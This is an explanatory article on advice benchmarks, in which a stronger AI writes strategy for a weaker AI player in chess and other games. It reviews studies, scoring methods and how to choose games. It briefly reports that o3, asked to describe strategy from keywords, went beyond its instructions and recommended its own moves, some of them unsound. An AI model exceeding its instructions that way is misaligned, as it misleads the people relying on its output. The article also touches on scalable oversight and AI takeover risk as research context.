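# Measuring how much a weaker AI system gains from a stronger one's strategic advice

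## What an advice benchmark measures

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems. In an advice benchmark, a stronger AI system (the adviser) explains to a weaker one (the player) how to play a game, and the evaluator records how much better the player then plays. The player is normally a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue the text it is given, called the prompt. The prompt contains the advice, the rules of the game and the current position.

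A toy example, with invented numbers, shows the parts. There are 21 counters on a table. Two sides take turns removing one, two or three of them, and whoever removes the last counter wins. The player moves first. Its opponent is a simple program that finds the best move about half the time and otherwise picks at random. (The game is old, and a current language model probably knows the trick to it, which would ruin it as a real test.)

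The player first plays 100 games with only the rules in its prompt and wins 30, so its unaided score is a 30% win rate. Then the adviser writes two sentences: "Take one counter at the start. After that, whatever your opponent takes, take enough to make four." The player plays another 100 games with those sentences in its prompt and everything else unchanged, and wins 72, so its advised score is 72%. Finally, the adviser plays 100 games itself and wins them all, since the side that moves first and follows the rule cannot lose. This makes the ceiling score 100%. If the adviser plays too poorly to set a useful ceiling, the evaluator can take one from a game engine, a program that calculates strong moves, such as Stockfish for chess.

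The advice gain is 72 minus 30, or 42 percentage points out of a possible 70. The advised score of 72% means little without the other two scores. A player that wins 70% unaided would have gained only 2 points, and without the ceiling nobody could tell whether 42 points is most of the available gain or a small part of it. The advice in this game was complete and correct, so the 28 remaining losses were due to the player's mistakes, perhaps miscounting or dropping the rule halfway through. In a harder game, the advice could equally be at fault, and the three scores alone would not show whether the adviser or the player caused the losses. The gain was measured for one adviser and one player, on one game, against one opponent.

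### Advice, delegation and training

Strategic advice tells the player what to aim for and how to respond across many situations. "Take one counter" is not strategic advice, because it is right on the first turn and may well be wrong on the second. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) defines a move as a decision in a single position. A complete strategy assigns a move to every position in which it is the player's turn, and a partial strategy does this for some of those positions. A complete strategy for the counters game has at most 21 entries, but nobody could write one out for chess. Advice about chess therefore has to be general, and the player has to work out what it implies for the position on the board.

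If the adviser instead sees each position and names the move, the player is delegating the decision and has nothing to work out. The player's score rises to the adviser's, and the evaluator has measured how well the adviser plays, which could be done more simply without the player. The difference between advice and delegation also matters when people receive the help. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024) covers twelve games of Diplomacy, a board game in which rival powers negotiate by private message. An AI suggested moves, messages, both or neither to human players. Suggested moves were associated with slightly better results. People who got only suggested messages did no better than people who got no advice, although people who got both did better than people who got only moves. Twelve games is a small sample and these are correlations, but a single figure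 for "AI help" would not have shown how much of the benefit depended on moves that people could simply copy.

Retraining changes the player itself. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) had two equally strong agents play each other, estimated the value of each step, and trained a weaker agent to imitate the steps most likely to lead to a win. The weaker agent then won significantly more, though the benefit first grew and then shrank as the strong players pulled further ahead of it. The agents never exchanged explanations, and what the weaker one learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, where a person cannot read it. By contrast, anyone can read an adviser's text, correct it, or give it to a different player, and deleting it from the prompt restores exactly the player that produced the unaided score.

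"Teaching" can mean either retraining a model or giving it advice. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) uses one framework for both. In its mathematics experiments, a learner model is trained on an instructor model's answers. Only its game experiments, which put the stronger model's text in the prompt, involve advice in the sense used here.

Ordinary game benchmarks do not test advice. *GENSTRAT* (2026), for instance, rates models by the chips each one wins per game across 50 games. Allen and McDonald (2026) object that existing benchmarks miss the features that make a decision strategic: uncertainty, complexity, irreversible moves over several periods, and late or noisy feedback. The counters game has almost none of these features. But Allen and McDonald are also concerned with how well a model makes such decisions for itself, and a model that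 topped every benchmark of this kind could still be a poor adviser.

### Why measure it

A system can play a game well without being able to explain its strategy. Chess engines have long played better than any human, but their output is a tree of moves with numerical evaluations, and Cui and colleagues note that even skilled players struggle to understand the strategy behind an engine's suggestions. They quote Viswanathan Anand, the five-time world champion, who thinks that people can still disagree with an engine, "but we have lost the ability to explain why". Language models explain fluently, but their explanations may leave out the detail that decides the game. In *TextCraft*, Artiles, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built a strategy game for language models, and a weaker model won no games after reading a handbook that a stronger model had written from the rules alone.

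A player also needs some ability to use advice. Hu and colleagues had a model with 32 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size) write out the rules and some strategy for six games, including checkers, poker and Stratego. They gave this text to players of four sizes and compared their win rates with and without it. The smallest player, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worse with the text in every game, while the players with 14 and 32 billion mostly did better. All of these models are old by now, and at 20 matches per game a single result moves the win rate by five percentage points, so the size of any one difference is only a rough guide. Luck is a less likely explanation for the smallest model doing worse in all six games. Good advice can apparently hurt a player that cannot use it, and an evaluator who tested only one player might blame the adviser.

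Developers already pair a cheap model, which does the work, with a stronger one that it consults on hard decisions, and Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) turned this arrangement into a ready-made tool. Those who pay for the stronger model have a commercial reason to want to know how much its advice adds.

The more important reason to measure this is that people will increasingly take advice from AI systems more knowledgeable than they are. Experiments with people are slow and expensive. A weak language model can serve as a rough stand-in because it can play hundreds of games without fatigue or any memory of earlier experimental conditions.

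The set-up has a precedent in "sandwiching", which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 as a way to practise supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then judge the result. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simple version with an answer key in place of the experts. While chatting with an assistant that made frequent mistakes, participants answered either 100 hard exam questions or 100 questions about stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes for each story. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they had unaided. In each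 of the two groups of five, one participant's unaided score was higher than the model's best. The researchers excluded both from the analysis because the design requires people who lack something the model can supply.

An advice benchmark keeps that structure but replaces the person with a weak model and the answer key with the outcome of a game. Bowman's participants could question the assistant, check it for consistency and overrule it, which is presumably how they outscored it. A weak model with a page of advice in its prompt cannot question the adviser. Its gain suggests what a person might gain, but only experiments with people can show how closely the two match.

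Lukas Finnveden makes a broader case for testing AI advice in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), published by the research organisation Forethought ("epistemics" here means how people and institutions come to know things). He thinks most of the risk of AI systems seizing control comes from "unforced errors", because nearly everyone in power wants to avoid that outcome but many of them underestimate the danger. He writes that his probability of a takeover would more than halve if he expected people to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it. So it matters whether AI becomes good at forecasting, policy and geopolitical strategy early enough to help with decisions about this risk. He sees no guarantee that it will, since people usually get better feedback when building new technology than when trying to understand the world. In an earlier Forethought essay, *Project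 ideas* (2024), he says it is unclear whether AI will be able to analyse such problems before or after the capabilities that cause them arrive.

As one of his remedies, he proposes benchmarks for forecasting and for what he calls "ambitious epistemic assistance", which would include flexible help with policy analysis and with working out where threats might come from. A good benchmark gives developers a target and shows companies and governments what the technology can do while they still have time to prepare for using it. He says he is unsure about the second effect, since people may judge a model by their gut impression of how smart it is and ignore specialised results.

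Finnveden's argument supports finding out whether AI advice on important questions is any good. He does not propose a test in which a stronger AI advises a weaker one on a game, and nothing in his essay helps determine whether advice about a game is a fair sample of advice on important questions.

### How much direct work exists

The test itself appears in a short, undated forum post, *Seeking feedback on this AI Safety proposal*, whose author admits to having no experience with AI experiments. The post is motivated by the worry that AI systems might simply tell people what to do. It proposes measuring an alternative, in which GPT-4 writes prompts that a human could understand and the much weaker GPT-2 uses them to play chess as well as possible. The post already outlines most of the design problems. It suggests penalising prompts that humans cannot follow and capping the advice at, say,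 100 bits of information, so that the adviser has to choose what matters most. It also suggests moving on to simplified versions of the computer game Civilization and running some of the experiments with people. The author guesses that good advice would take the form of "in this cluster of situations, concentrate on that", though long decision trees might work better.

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have built a standard benchmark for how much a weaker AI system gains from a stronger one's strategic advice. *Teach2Eval* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is one related benchmark. It evaluates a model by its ability to teach weaker "student" models to perform tasks, and in the paper's later version the students' gains make up the score. Those gains are the right quantity to measure, but *Teach2Eval* tests teaching in general and does not use strategy games.

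LearnArena, the benchmark that Hu and colleagues built on their experiments, uses eight games but does not measure how much a weaker model gains from a stronger one's advice. Before each match, the model under test picks three of its earlier games and receives suggestions for improvement from Qwen2.5-32B, which is also its opponent in every match. Qwen2.5-32B is not always the stronger player, since GPT-4o won about three quarters of its games against it. The published table also gives only win rates with advice. Even a comparison with unaided play would not isolate the effect of the advice, because the model under test also gets a summary of the rules and analyses its own past games.

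Two studies from 2026 come closer to measuring what a weaker system gains from advice. Cui and colleagues had language models describe a chess engine's strategy in words, then compared the puzzle results of players who had the description, players who didn't, and the engine itself. Artiles and colleagues had a stronger model write handbooks for two weaker models, and the weaker models then faced opponents they had never trained against.

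## A complete example: chess strategies put into words

In a July 2026 study, Cui and colleagues built their test from chess puzzles, which are positions where one side has a strong continuation and has to find it. The player moves first, the two sides alternate for a fixed number of moves, and the player makes the last one. Puzzles suit this test because good and bad moves lead to very different positions. In a quieter position, several moves might be about equally good, so advice would help little.

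### Writing the advice

The chess knowledge comes from an engine, Stockfish 16, which builds a tree of moves. It finds the player's best first move, the opponent's three best replies and the best answer to each, then continues until the puzzle ends. An opponent typically has about 35 legal moves, so a tree covering all of them would soon become unmanageable. With only three replies, the tree for a three-move puzzle (counting each side's turn as one move) contains seven moves: the first move, three replies and three answers.

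A language model then receives the position and the tree, with instructions to write a "short and sweet" description of the strategy that another player could follow. Two OpenAI models wrote descriptions, o3 (the April 2025 version) and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that is weaker at chess.

In one puzzle, Black should capture a rook on the square d6 with the king. o3's description begins with that capture and then goes through White's replies. If White takes Black's queen, Black recaptures with a pawn. If White's bishop takes a knight, Black takes White's queen. If White gives check with a knight, Black captures it with a rook. The description mistakenly calls the rook on d6 a knight, but it gives the right square.

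The description is only weakly strategic. It covers several situations but names the move for each, so a player can succeed by looking up the matching situation. This is a form of leakage, meaning that the advice gives away the move to be played. The player keeps the description in its prompt for the whole puzzle and also sees the current position and the moves so far. The two models that wrote the descriptions also served as the players, so in some cases a model advises itself.

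### Turning a position into a score

Most puzzles stop before anyone has won, so the evaluator needs another measure of success. A language model grading the descriptions might give high scores to ones that are fluent but wrong. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found that 22% of the checkable statements in GPT-5.4's chess commentary were false, or 9.2% when the model could consult chess tools. In one of the paper's examples, a language-model judge gave 4.9 out of 5 to a commentary with errors in two of its three main claims.

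Cui and colleagues scored only the position that the player reached, not the written description. The drawback is that a description can misname a rook without lowering the score, as long as the player still finds the move.

Stockfish evaluates the final position in centipawns. A centipawn is traditionally a hundredth of a pawn, so +300 means an advantage worth about three pawns. A formula from the chess site Lichess converts this number (cp) into a win probability between 0 and 1:

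score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × cp))

A level position scores 0.5. An advantage of 100 centipawns scores 0.59, 300 scores 0.75, 600 scores 0.90 and 900 scores 0.96. The curve is symmetrical, so a player who is 300 centipawns behind scores 0.25. The first 300 centipawns of advantage add 0.25 to the score, while going from 600 to 900 adds only 0.06. Lichess explains that the curve flattens because losing 300 centipawns is a major blunder in a level game but makes almost no difference in one that is already won or lost. If the evaluator averaged raw centipawns, a few puzzles with enormous advantages would dominate the average.

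It is safer to read the score as a measure of how good the final position is than as the player's chance of winning. Lichess bases its curve on games among players rated 2300, who are far stronger than most people. Stockfish's documentation uses a different scale, on which an advantage of 100 centipawns gives the engine a 50% chance of beating an equally strong engine. Neither scale measures how often o3 or a student would go on to win.

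### Why the main line is not enough

The main line is the sequence of moves expected when both sides choose the best replies. A player could memorise it and still not know what to do as soon as the opponent played something else. Cui and colleagues illustrate the problem with tic-tac-toe. Suppose the player moves second and follows a fixed list of priorities: win if possible, otherwise block the opponent, otherwise take the centre, then a corner, then a side.

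A player who follows this list will draw against an opponent who opens in the centre, which is the best result available against good play. But the list fails if the opponent opens in a corner. The player takes the centre, the opponent takes the opposite corner, and the player, following the list, takes another corner. The opponent then wins by taking the last corner, which blocks the player's diagonal and threatens to complete two lines at once. Taking a side square instead would have saved the game. An evaluator who tried only the centre opening would have missed this flaw.

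Game theorists call this weakness exploitability, meaning how much a strategy loses against the opponent best suited to beating it. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) showed that ordinary matches can badly understate it. An agent they trained for Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker, lost 0.72 units per game to one strong opponent. An exact calculation showed that it would lose about 2.4 units per game to the worst possible opponent, averaged over the two seats, which is slightly worse than the result for random play.

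Calculating exploitability exactly requires working through the whole game tree, which is impossible in a game as large as chess. Exploitability is also a blunt measure. As Timbers and colleagues point out, a strong chess player who loses to one clever line is exactly as exploitable as a player who always resigns. To get the exact figure for a puzzle, an evaluator would have to ask the player for a move in every position that could arise, and each question to a language model or a student takes far more resources than a question to an engine.

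Cui and colleagues therefore use an approximation, which they call Tree-Expanded Puzzle Playing:

1. The player makes a move.
2. Stockfish lists the opponent's three best replies.
3. The player answers each of the three, and Stockfish evaluates the resulting positions.
4. The evaluator keeps the position that is worst for the player, discards the other two and returns to step 2.

The puzzle's score comes from the last position kept. In a seven-move puzzle, the player has to choose 10 moves, compared with 40 if the evaluator followed every branch, and the difference grows with the length of the puzzle.

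The procedure can miss weaknesses. The evaluator may discard a reply that looks harmless now but would cause the most trouble two moves later. A reply too poor to make Stockfish's top three might still confuse the player. The published score is therefore an upper limit on how well the player would do against the most damaging possible opponent.

A more important restriction is that the advice and the test both use the opponent's three best replies. If players keep making the best moves, every reply they meet will have been in the tree, although the written description may have left it out. So the procedure tests whether the player can follow side lines that the adviser knew about, not whether the player can cope with new ones.

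### What the players gained

The main experiment used 100 puzzles from the Lichess database and ran each condition five times.

| Help for the player | o3 score | o3 gain | gpt-oss-120b score | gpt-oss-120b gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.622 | – | 0.195 | – |
| Self-reflection alone | 0.698 | +0.076 | 0.142 | −0.053 |
| Concept keywords | 0.611 | −0.011 | 0.320 | +0.125 |
| Raw tree | 0.851 | +0.229 | 0.602 | +0.407 |
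| Tree described by o3 | 0.813 | +0.191 | 0.580 | +0.385 |
| Tree described by gpt-oss-120b | 0.795 | +0.173 | 0.619 | +0.424 |
| Optimal (Stockfish plays) | 0.877 | +0.255 | 0.877 | +0.682 |

The standard deviation between runs was at most 0.05 for these conditions, so the gains from described trees are much too large to come from run-to-run variation. But all five runs used the same descriptions and puzzles, and a different set of either might have given somewhat different results.

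gpt-oss-120b usually ended up in a worse position than its opponent when it played unaided, and in a better one when it had a description. Its gain was about twice o3's, but it started much further below the ceiling. Comparing how well the two players used their advice would require dividing each player's gain by the gain available to it, which gives the share of the gap it closed.

In the self-reflection condition, the player proposed a move, a language model criticized it, and the player could then choose again. This gave o3 less than half the benefit of a described tree and did not help gpt-oss-120b. More thinking time alone therefore probably doesn't explain most of the gain from advice.

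The prompts for advised and unaided play also differed slightly. The unaided prompt included an instruction to consider all the player's possible moves and the opponent's responses. The advised prompt omitted that instruction, listed the earlier moves and attributed the strategy to a chess expert. Players who received only concept keywords also got the advised prompt, and o3's score barely changed, so the wording probably matters little for o3. For gpt-oss-120b, part of the 0.125 gain from keywords might be due to the different prompt.

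Cui and colleagues conclude that putting a strategy into words helps but loses information. Their results support this when o3 is the player. They tested eight kinds of description based on the tree, using two writers, with and without keywords and with and without revision. Seven gave o3 a lower score than the raw tree did, and one gave it the same score. For gpt-oss-120b, four of the eight did better than the raw tree and four did worse, so prose may be about as useful to a weaker player as the data it came from.

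Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent*, found a similar loss in a different setting and called it "verbalization debt". They trained two versions of a language model to work with a chess engine on tasks such as commentary and imitating human play. One version received the engine's top moves and evaluations as text. The other also received a direct feed of the engine's internal activity, and it did consistently better. The text only listed moves and numbers, so the result does not show how much a well-written explanation would lose.

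Describing a strategy in words takes less space than writing out its tree of moves, and the description grows much more slowly as the tree covers more replies. With six replies at each turn, some trees are too long for o3 to read. For one three-move puzzle, going from one reply to five increased the tree from 3 moves to 11 but only about doubled the length of o3's description. In longer puzzles, the models sometimes kept their descriptions short by leaving out whole branches.

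### Concepts without moves, and advice that hurt

Concept keywords are themes that Lichess users have attached to a puzzle by vote, such as "fork", in which one piece attacks two others at once. They are the closest thing in the study to general strategic advice, but a player who knows that the solution involves a fork still has to find the fork, and the keywords helped little on their own.

Cui and colleagues also asked the language models to turn the keywords into a description without seeing the tree. When o3 wrote these descriptions, gpt-oss-120b's score rose by 0.280, far more than with the keywords alone. The researchers read the descriptions and found that o3 had gone beyond its instructions by recommending its own concrete moves. Some of these moves were unsound. In the puzzle about the rook on d6, both models advised capturing with Black's queen, but only the king could legally capture.

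Some descriptions made o3 play worse than it did with no advice. It scored 0.622 unaided, but 0.519 with descriptions that gpt-oss-120b wrote from the keywords, and 0.421 when gpt-oss-120b had also revised them in response to criticism. With its own revised keyword descriptions, o3 scored 0.558. The player's prompt told o3 to try to follow the strategy, and it evidently did so at times when it would have played better using its own judgement.

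Revision had mixed effects on tree-based descriptions too. A second copy of the writing model criticised the text and the writer revised it, for up to three rounds. When o3 was writer and critic, revision raised its own score from 0.813 to 0.851 and gpt-oss-120b's from 0.580 to 0.654. When gpt-oss-120b was writer and critic, o3's score fell from 0.795 to 0.678 and gpt-oss-120b's from 0.619 to 0.525. One of gpt-oss-120b's revised texts grew into a long and mostly wrong analysis that described the game as essentially lost for Black, although the tree led to a winning position for Black.

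### Testing the descriptions on people

Thirty university students then replaced the language models. They solved 30 puzzles from *Chess Tactics for Kids*, a book whose printed solutions served as the human-written advice. Each student had ten puzzles with no advice, ten with the book's solution and ten with o3's description of the engine's tree. The researchers rotated the puzzles so that each appeared in all three conditions, and balanced the groups by playing strength.

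The book's solutions are much shorter than o3's descriptions. For one puzzle, the book explains in a single sentence that White can give up the queen because a knight fork will win it back. o3 names the same first move and then goes through Black's three main replies. It also mistakes a black knight for a pawn, an error one of the students pointed out.

The researchers could not go back to the students for more moves, so the students entered a move for every position in a tree prepared in advance. If a student made a wrong move on the branch being scored, scoring stopped there. The researchers scored o3 the same way for comparison. The optimal score on these puzzles is 0.722.

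| Description | Students, main line only | Students, three replies | o3, main line only | o3, three replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 0.437 | 0.480 | 0.387 |
| From the book | 0.573 | 0.531 | 0.646 | 0.588 |
| Written by o3 | 0.604 | 0.513 | 0.722 | 0.619 |

With its own description, o3 played perfectly on the main line, but its score dropped by 0.103 when the opponent could choose among three replies. A test of the main line alone would have missed this weakness. The students did better with o3's descriptions than with the book's solutions on the main line, but slightly worse once side lines counted. In both tests, o3 did better with its own descriptions.

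Cui and colleagues take this as a sign that people and language models may benefit from different kinds of description. They may well be right, but the evidence is thin. With 30 students and a standard deviation of about 0.12 in their scores, a difference of 0.018 between two kinds of advice could easily be chance. The idea does have some support, since players in all three rating bands did better with the book when side lines counted. The evidence that both kinds of advice helped people is stronger, with gains of 0.076 to 0.152.

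### A less familiar game

The researchers repeated part of the test with Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, which has much less English text written about it online. They used 50 positions, each played for five moves. o3 scored 0.083 without help, 0.453 with the raw tree, and 0.388 with its own description of the tree. The optimal score was 0.651.

These gains are larger than o3's in chess, but even with the raw tree, o3 fell 0.198 short of optimal, compared with 0.026 in chess. The tree contains the right moves, so a player who followed them should have scored close to optimal. Cui and colleagues suggest that o3 treated the tree as a hint and still relied on its own ability. It may also have misread positions or notation that it rarely saw in training. The scores are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

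### Whose strength the test measured

The same description can help one player far more than another, which Cui and colleagues list among the study's limitations. Their scores measure only how useful a description is to a given class of players. The players also become outdated quickly. o3 was a strong chess player for a language model. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, placed it third among leading models as of February 2026. But Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, had estimated its rating at only 758 when it used little reasoning, slightly above the Chess.com average.

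Newer models play much better. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) rates GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201 on the Lichess scale, which is not directly comparable with Chess.com's. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, each model chose an acceptable first move about 82% of the time, but only about two thirds of the full lines they predicted were free of mistakes. If such a model replaced o3 as the player, its unaided score would probably be higher, leaving less room for the same advice to improve it.

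The adviser's role is a bigger problem for measuring how much a stronger AI system's own strategic knowledge helps a weaker one. In the tree-based conditions, Stockfish supplied the strategy and the language model partly translated it. To score well, the model had to turn a correct list of moves into usable prose, which it could do without understanding why the moves were good. Although gpt-oss-120b was a far weaker player than o3, its descriptions of the tree worked about as well.

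An adviser writing from keywords alone had to rely more on its own chess knowledge. In this setting, o3's descriptions raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 0.280, while gpt-oss-120b's own descriptions raised it by only 0.058.

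## Choosing the game and the opponents

Cui and colleagues used chess, where an engine supplied both the strategy and the ceiling score. But chess left o3 little room to improve, and language models are trained on a great deal of writing about it. In another game, a model might have more room to benefit from advice and rely less on what it has memorized.

A suitable game has six properties. The adviser plays it much better than the player does, and its strategy can be put into words. The player can read the state of the game and make legal moves. The evaluator can score the outcome, memorised play is of little use, and luck averages out over a reasonable number of games. The evaluator can check each property in a small pilot before the full run.

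### Checks that take a few dozen games

To check the gap in skill between the adviser and the player, the evaluator has each play the intended opponent without advice. In the *TextCraft* tournament that Artiles and colleagues ran, GPT-6 Astra won 96 of its 100 games and Claude Haiku 4.5 won 4, which leaves Haiku plenty of room to improve. But the tournament paired models with similar scores, so those two mostly faced different opponents, whereas a pilot should use the same opponent for both.

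The evaluator should check separately that the player can make legal moves, because a player that cannot operate the game will look like one with no strategy. Kolasani and colleagues had more than 40 language models play chess against a program that picks legal moves at random. Models without extended reasoning lost 72% of their games by failing to produce a valid action and only 3% by checkmate. These models are old, but the format of the game can affect newer ones too. At low reasoning effort, o4-mini scored 73% when it had to request the board and the list of legal moves through separate commands, and 97% when the prompt already contained both. A handbook that reminded the player how the commands work could produce a similar gain without containing any strategy. The evaluator should therefore settle the format first and confirm that the unaided player can finish games and beat an opponent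 that moves at random.

A model can understand the game state and still give many orders that fail. Haiku answered nearly every question correctly in *TextCraft*'s reading quiz, yet 92 of its 100 tournament games were in a group characterized by frequent failed orders and a late army. Counting failed orders in the pilot would reveal this problem.

A good score rises whenever play improves. To test one, the evaluator can have a few players of known strength play the game and check whether the score ranks them correctly. Ranking the models in *GENSTRAT* by games won instead of chips gives a noticeably different order (a correlation of 0.77), because some models win many games but few chips. The player needs to know whether it is being scored on games or chips.

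Luck is easiest to control in games with a shuffled deck. *GENSTRAT* plays every deal twice, with the two models swapping seats. An advice benchmark can also give the advised and unaided players the same deals from the same seats. This removes most of the luck of the cards, though a language model may still choose different moves in the same position. To check quickly whether the benchmark has enough games, the evaluator can run the unaided player on two separate batches of deals. If the two scores differ by as much as the gain the evaluator hopes to detect, the benchmark needs more games. How many more depends on how the gain is calculated.

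### Which games advice helps with

A good explanation makes some games easy, but others still take practice. *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) compared ten small video games in which coloured squares move around a grid. Players have to discover which squares are deadly, which are useful and how to win.

The researchers divided 120 people into three groups of 40. One group learned from experience alone, another also received a message from a person who had already played, and the third received a message from a computer model that had played. Each person played five of the games. The researchers also ran the computer model 20 times in each condition. The model works out a game's rules as it plays and uses a language model to interpret and write messages. The instructions gave participants 15 lives to complete a game's four levels, but the results use a budget of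 ten.

The score is the normalised area under the learning curve, a plot of levels completed against lives used, and runs from 0 to 1. A player who clears all the levels early scores high, and one who clears them with the last few lives scores low, so the score combines how far players got with how quickly they learned. Messages from people raised other people's scores by 0.12 and messages from the model raised them by 0.15, a difference that could be due to chance. The model gained 0.04 from people's messages and 0.09 from its own messages.

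The averages hide large differences between games. In *jaws*, *beesAndBirds* and *pushBoulders*, the main dangers are easy to describe, and both people and the model benefited from advice. They also benefited in *avoidGeorge*, where the key strategy is hard to guess. In *relational*, players have to push objects together to create new ones, and those who had read about this found the essential combinations 43% to 83% faster.

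People gained very little in *aliens*, *missileCommand* and *plaqueAttack*, where quick reactions decide the result. In *plaqueAttack*, players who had read that they could revive their allies learned to do it 43% to 62% faster. But people's overall scores hardly improved, because they still could not act on the advice quickly enough.

A language model in a turn-based game does not need quick reactions. Exact calculation may play a similar role in games such as chess.

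The experiment probably overstates how much *strategic* advice would help, because the players did not know the rules and most messages explained at least some of them, such as which colours kill. In an advice benchmark, the player has the rules with or without advice. Colas and colleagues also had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, play the games directly. It did not learn significantly better with advice, and solved the first level in only three of the ten games when it had advice. The model dates from 2024 and may have been too weak to use what it read.

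To check whether a game's strategy can be put into words, the evaluator can write the best advice possible by hand and give it to the player for a few dozen games. If careful human advice has no effect on the player's results, the game is unlikely to distinguish good advisers from bad ones.

### Memorised play

Popular games pose another problem, because a player that learned the strategy in training has little to gain from advice. Partial knowledge is worse, because it can produce a misleading gain. A handbook that names a familiar opening may prompt the player to recall the rest of that opening, and the evaluator would then credit the adviser with knowledge the player already had. The adviser might also be repeating a textbook, which shows little about how well it could explain a strategy it had worked out for itself.

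Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) provide a ready-made check in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*. They asked language models for the best move in three sets of 500 positions. Each familiar position had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The researchers created the less familiar positions by playing ten random moves for each side and discarding any position that was in the database. They created the least familiar set by scattering the kings and up to ten other pieces per side across the board.

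| Share of illegal moves | Familiar | After random moves | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The rules are the same in all three sets, so a player who had fully mastered them should not break them more often when the pieces stand in odd places. The legal moves also got worse, but that is weaker evidence because Pleiss and colleagues accept that unfamiliar positions may also be harder. Both models in the table used their lowest reasoning settings. More reasoning helped GPT-5 a great deal but did not close the gap. At moderate effort, it lost an average of 12 centipawns per move in familiar positions and 299 with scattered pieces, with each illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000.

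An evaluator can run the unaided player on the same three sets and divide its average loss in each by a random mover's average loss, which allows for some of the difference in difficulty. If the player does far better in familiar positions, the benchmark should leave those out. The scattered positions are probably too strange to replace them, because a player that makes illegal moves half the time fails the earlier check. Positions reached by random moves look like the better compromise.

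### Games generated on demand

A more thorough solution is to use games that nobody has played before. *GENSTRAT* generates two-player card games with betting and hidden cards. The program uses a random number to assemble a deck, private hands and a sequence of phases, such as betting, auctions, simultaneous choices and chances to look at an opponent's card. It writes the rulebook from the same components, so the same number always produces the same game and rulebook.

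Many random combinations make poor games. The program simulates 2,000 deals of each game with random play and rejects it if, for example, players make more than ten moves each on average or one seat wins more than 65% of the decided deals. Of 12,351 attempts, 2,000 passed, and the developers chose 50 that differed as much as possible from one another.

One of the 50 games uses eight cards: the ten, jack, queen and king of two suits. Each player gets three cards and ten chips. The higher total wins, but each king loses three points and a pair of jacks adds three. A king therefore counts for 10, the same as a ten and less than a jack. A player who relies on poker habits will overvalue kings, and one sentence of advice could correct the mistake.

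The developers measure complexity along five axes, using simple simulated players instead of language models:

- State space is the number of different situations that players meet in 3,000 deals of random play, on a logarithmic scale.
- Temporal contingency is the degree to which the best action now depends on later play and unseen cards.
- Opponent dependence is how much the relative value of the available actions changes from one opponent to another.
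- Information is how much a simple search program loses if it ignores its own cards when planning.
- Precision is the cost of narrowly missing the best action, for example by betting slightly too much.

Temporal contingency turned out to separate the language models best. To calculate it, the program tries every legal action at a decision under 360 combinations of later play, opponents and unseen cards. The results vary for three reasons: some actions are better on average, some circumstances are better whatever the player does, and the advantage of one action over another changes with the circumstances. Temporal contingency is the last component's share of the total variance, averaged over decisions:

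temporal contingency = variance from action and circumstances interacting / total variance

A game can score high on this measure even if planning doesn't matter in it. The developers point out that guessing a hidden coin toss would score the maximum of 1, since the right guess depends entirely on the coin. No advice could help with that, so evaluators who use this measure to choose games should also confirm that strong players beat weak ones.

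The results include three models added in September 2026: GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1. On the easiest third of the games, Astra's rating was only 0.12 chips per game higher than that of Qwen 3.5, one of the weakest models. On the hardest third, it was 2.30 chips higher. The developers partly used the models' results to decide which games were hard, which exaggerates the contrast. But when they sorted the games by temporal contingency alone, the difference between the best and worst models still grew from 1.8 chips to 5.0. The September ratings are less certain than the others because those models played only three to five opponents each.

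How much room a game leaves for improvement depends on who is playing. The developers calculated perfect play for 27 of the games. Five leading models broke even against it, and Astra made no measurable mistake in 99.1% of its decisions. The three weakest models lost 0.88 chips per deal. On these games, a leading model could advise but would be a poor choice of player, since it has almost nothing left to learn about playing soundly. A weak model still has room to improve, and the evaluator knows exactly what perfect play would achieve. The hardest games leave more room but are mostly too large to solve, so the evaluator would have to use the adviser's own results as the ceiling.

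A model can't recall the solution to a game whose rules are new, but it can still apply general knowledge of betting and bluffing. *GENSTRAT* is meant to measure that knowledge. An advice benchmark has to separate it from what the adviser adds, which is one reason to measure the model's unaided score on every new game.

### Fixed engines, language models and adaptive opponents

The same advice can look excellent against one opponent and useless against another. Results are easiest to compare, even across years, when the opponents are programs that never change. *BotzoneBench* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds ladders of opponents for eight games from the programs on Botzone, an online competition platform. The lowest level plays random legal moves, and each higher level typically beats the one below in 70% to 90% of games. A language model keeps climbing as long as it wins at least half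 of its decided games.

Large steps between opponent levels can hide a gain. In chess, each of the five leading models that Li and colleagues tested reached a level where it won no games. An advised player could improve considerably at that level and still lose every game, so the measured advice gain would be zero. Kolasani and colleagues used a chess engine with finer steps of about 125 rating points. A sensible target for the pilot is a level where the unaided player wins perhaps a quarter of its games and the adviser wins most of them.

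Fixed programs also repeat the same patterns of play. If the adviser has seen games against a program that always attacks early, its advice may work only against early attacks. Li and colleagues reduce this risk by using up to four programs per level, built by different methods where possible.

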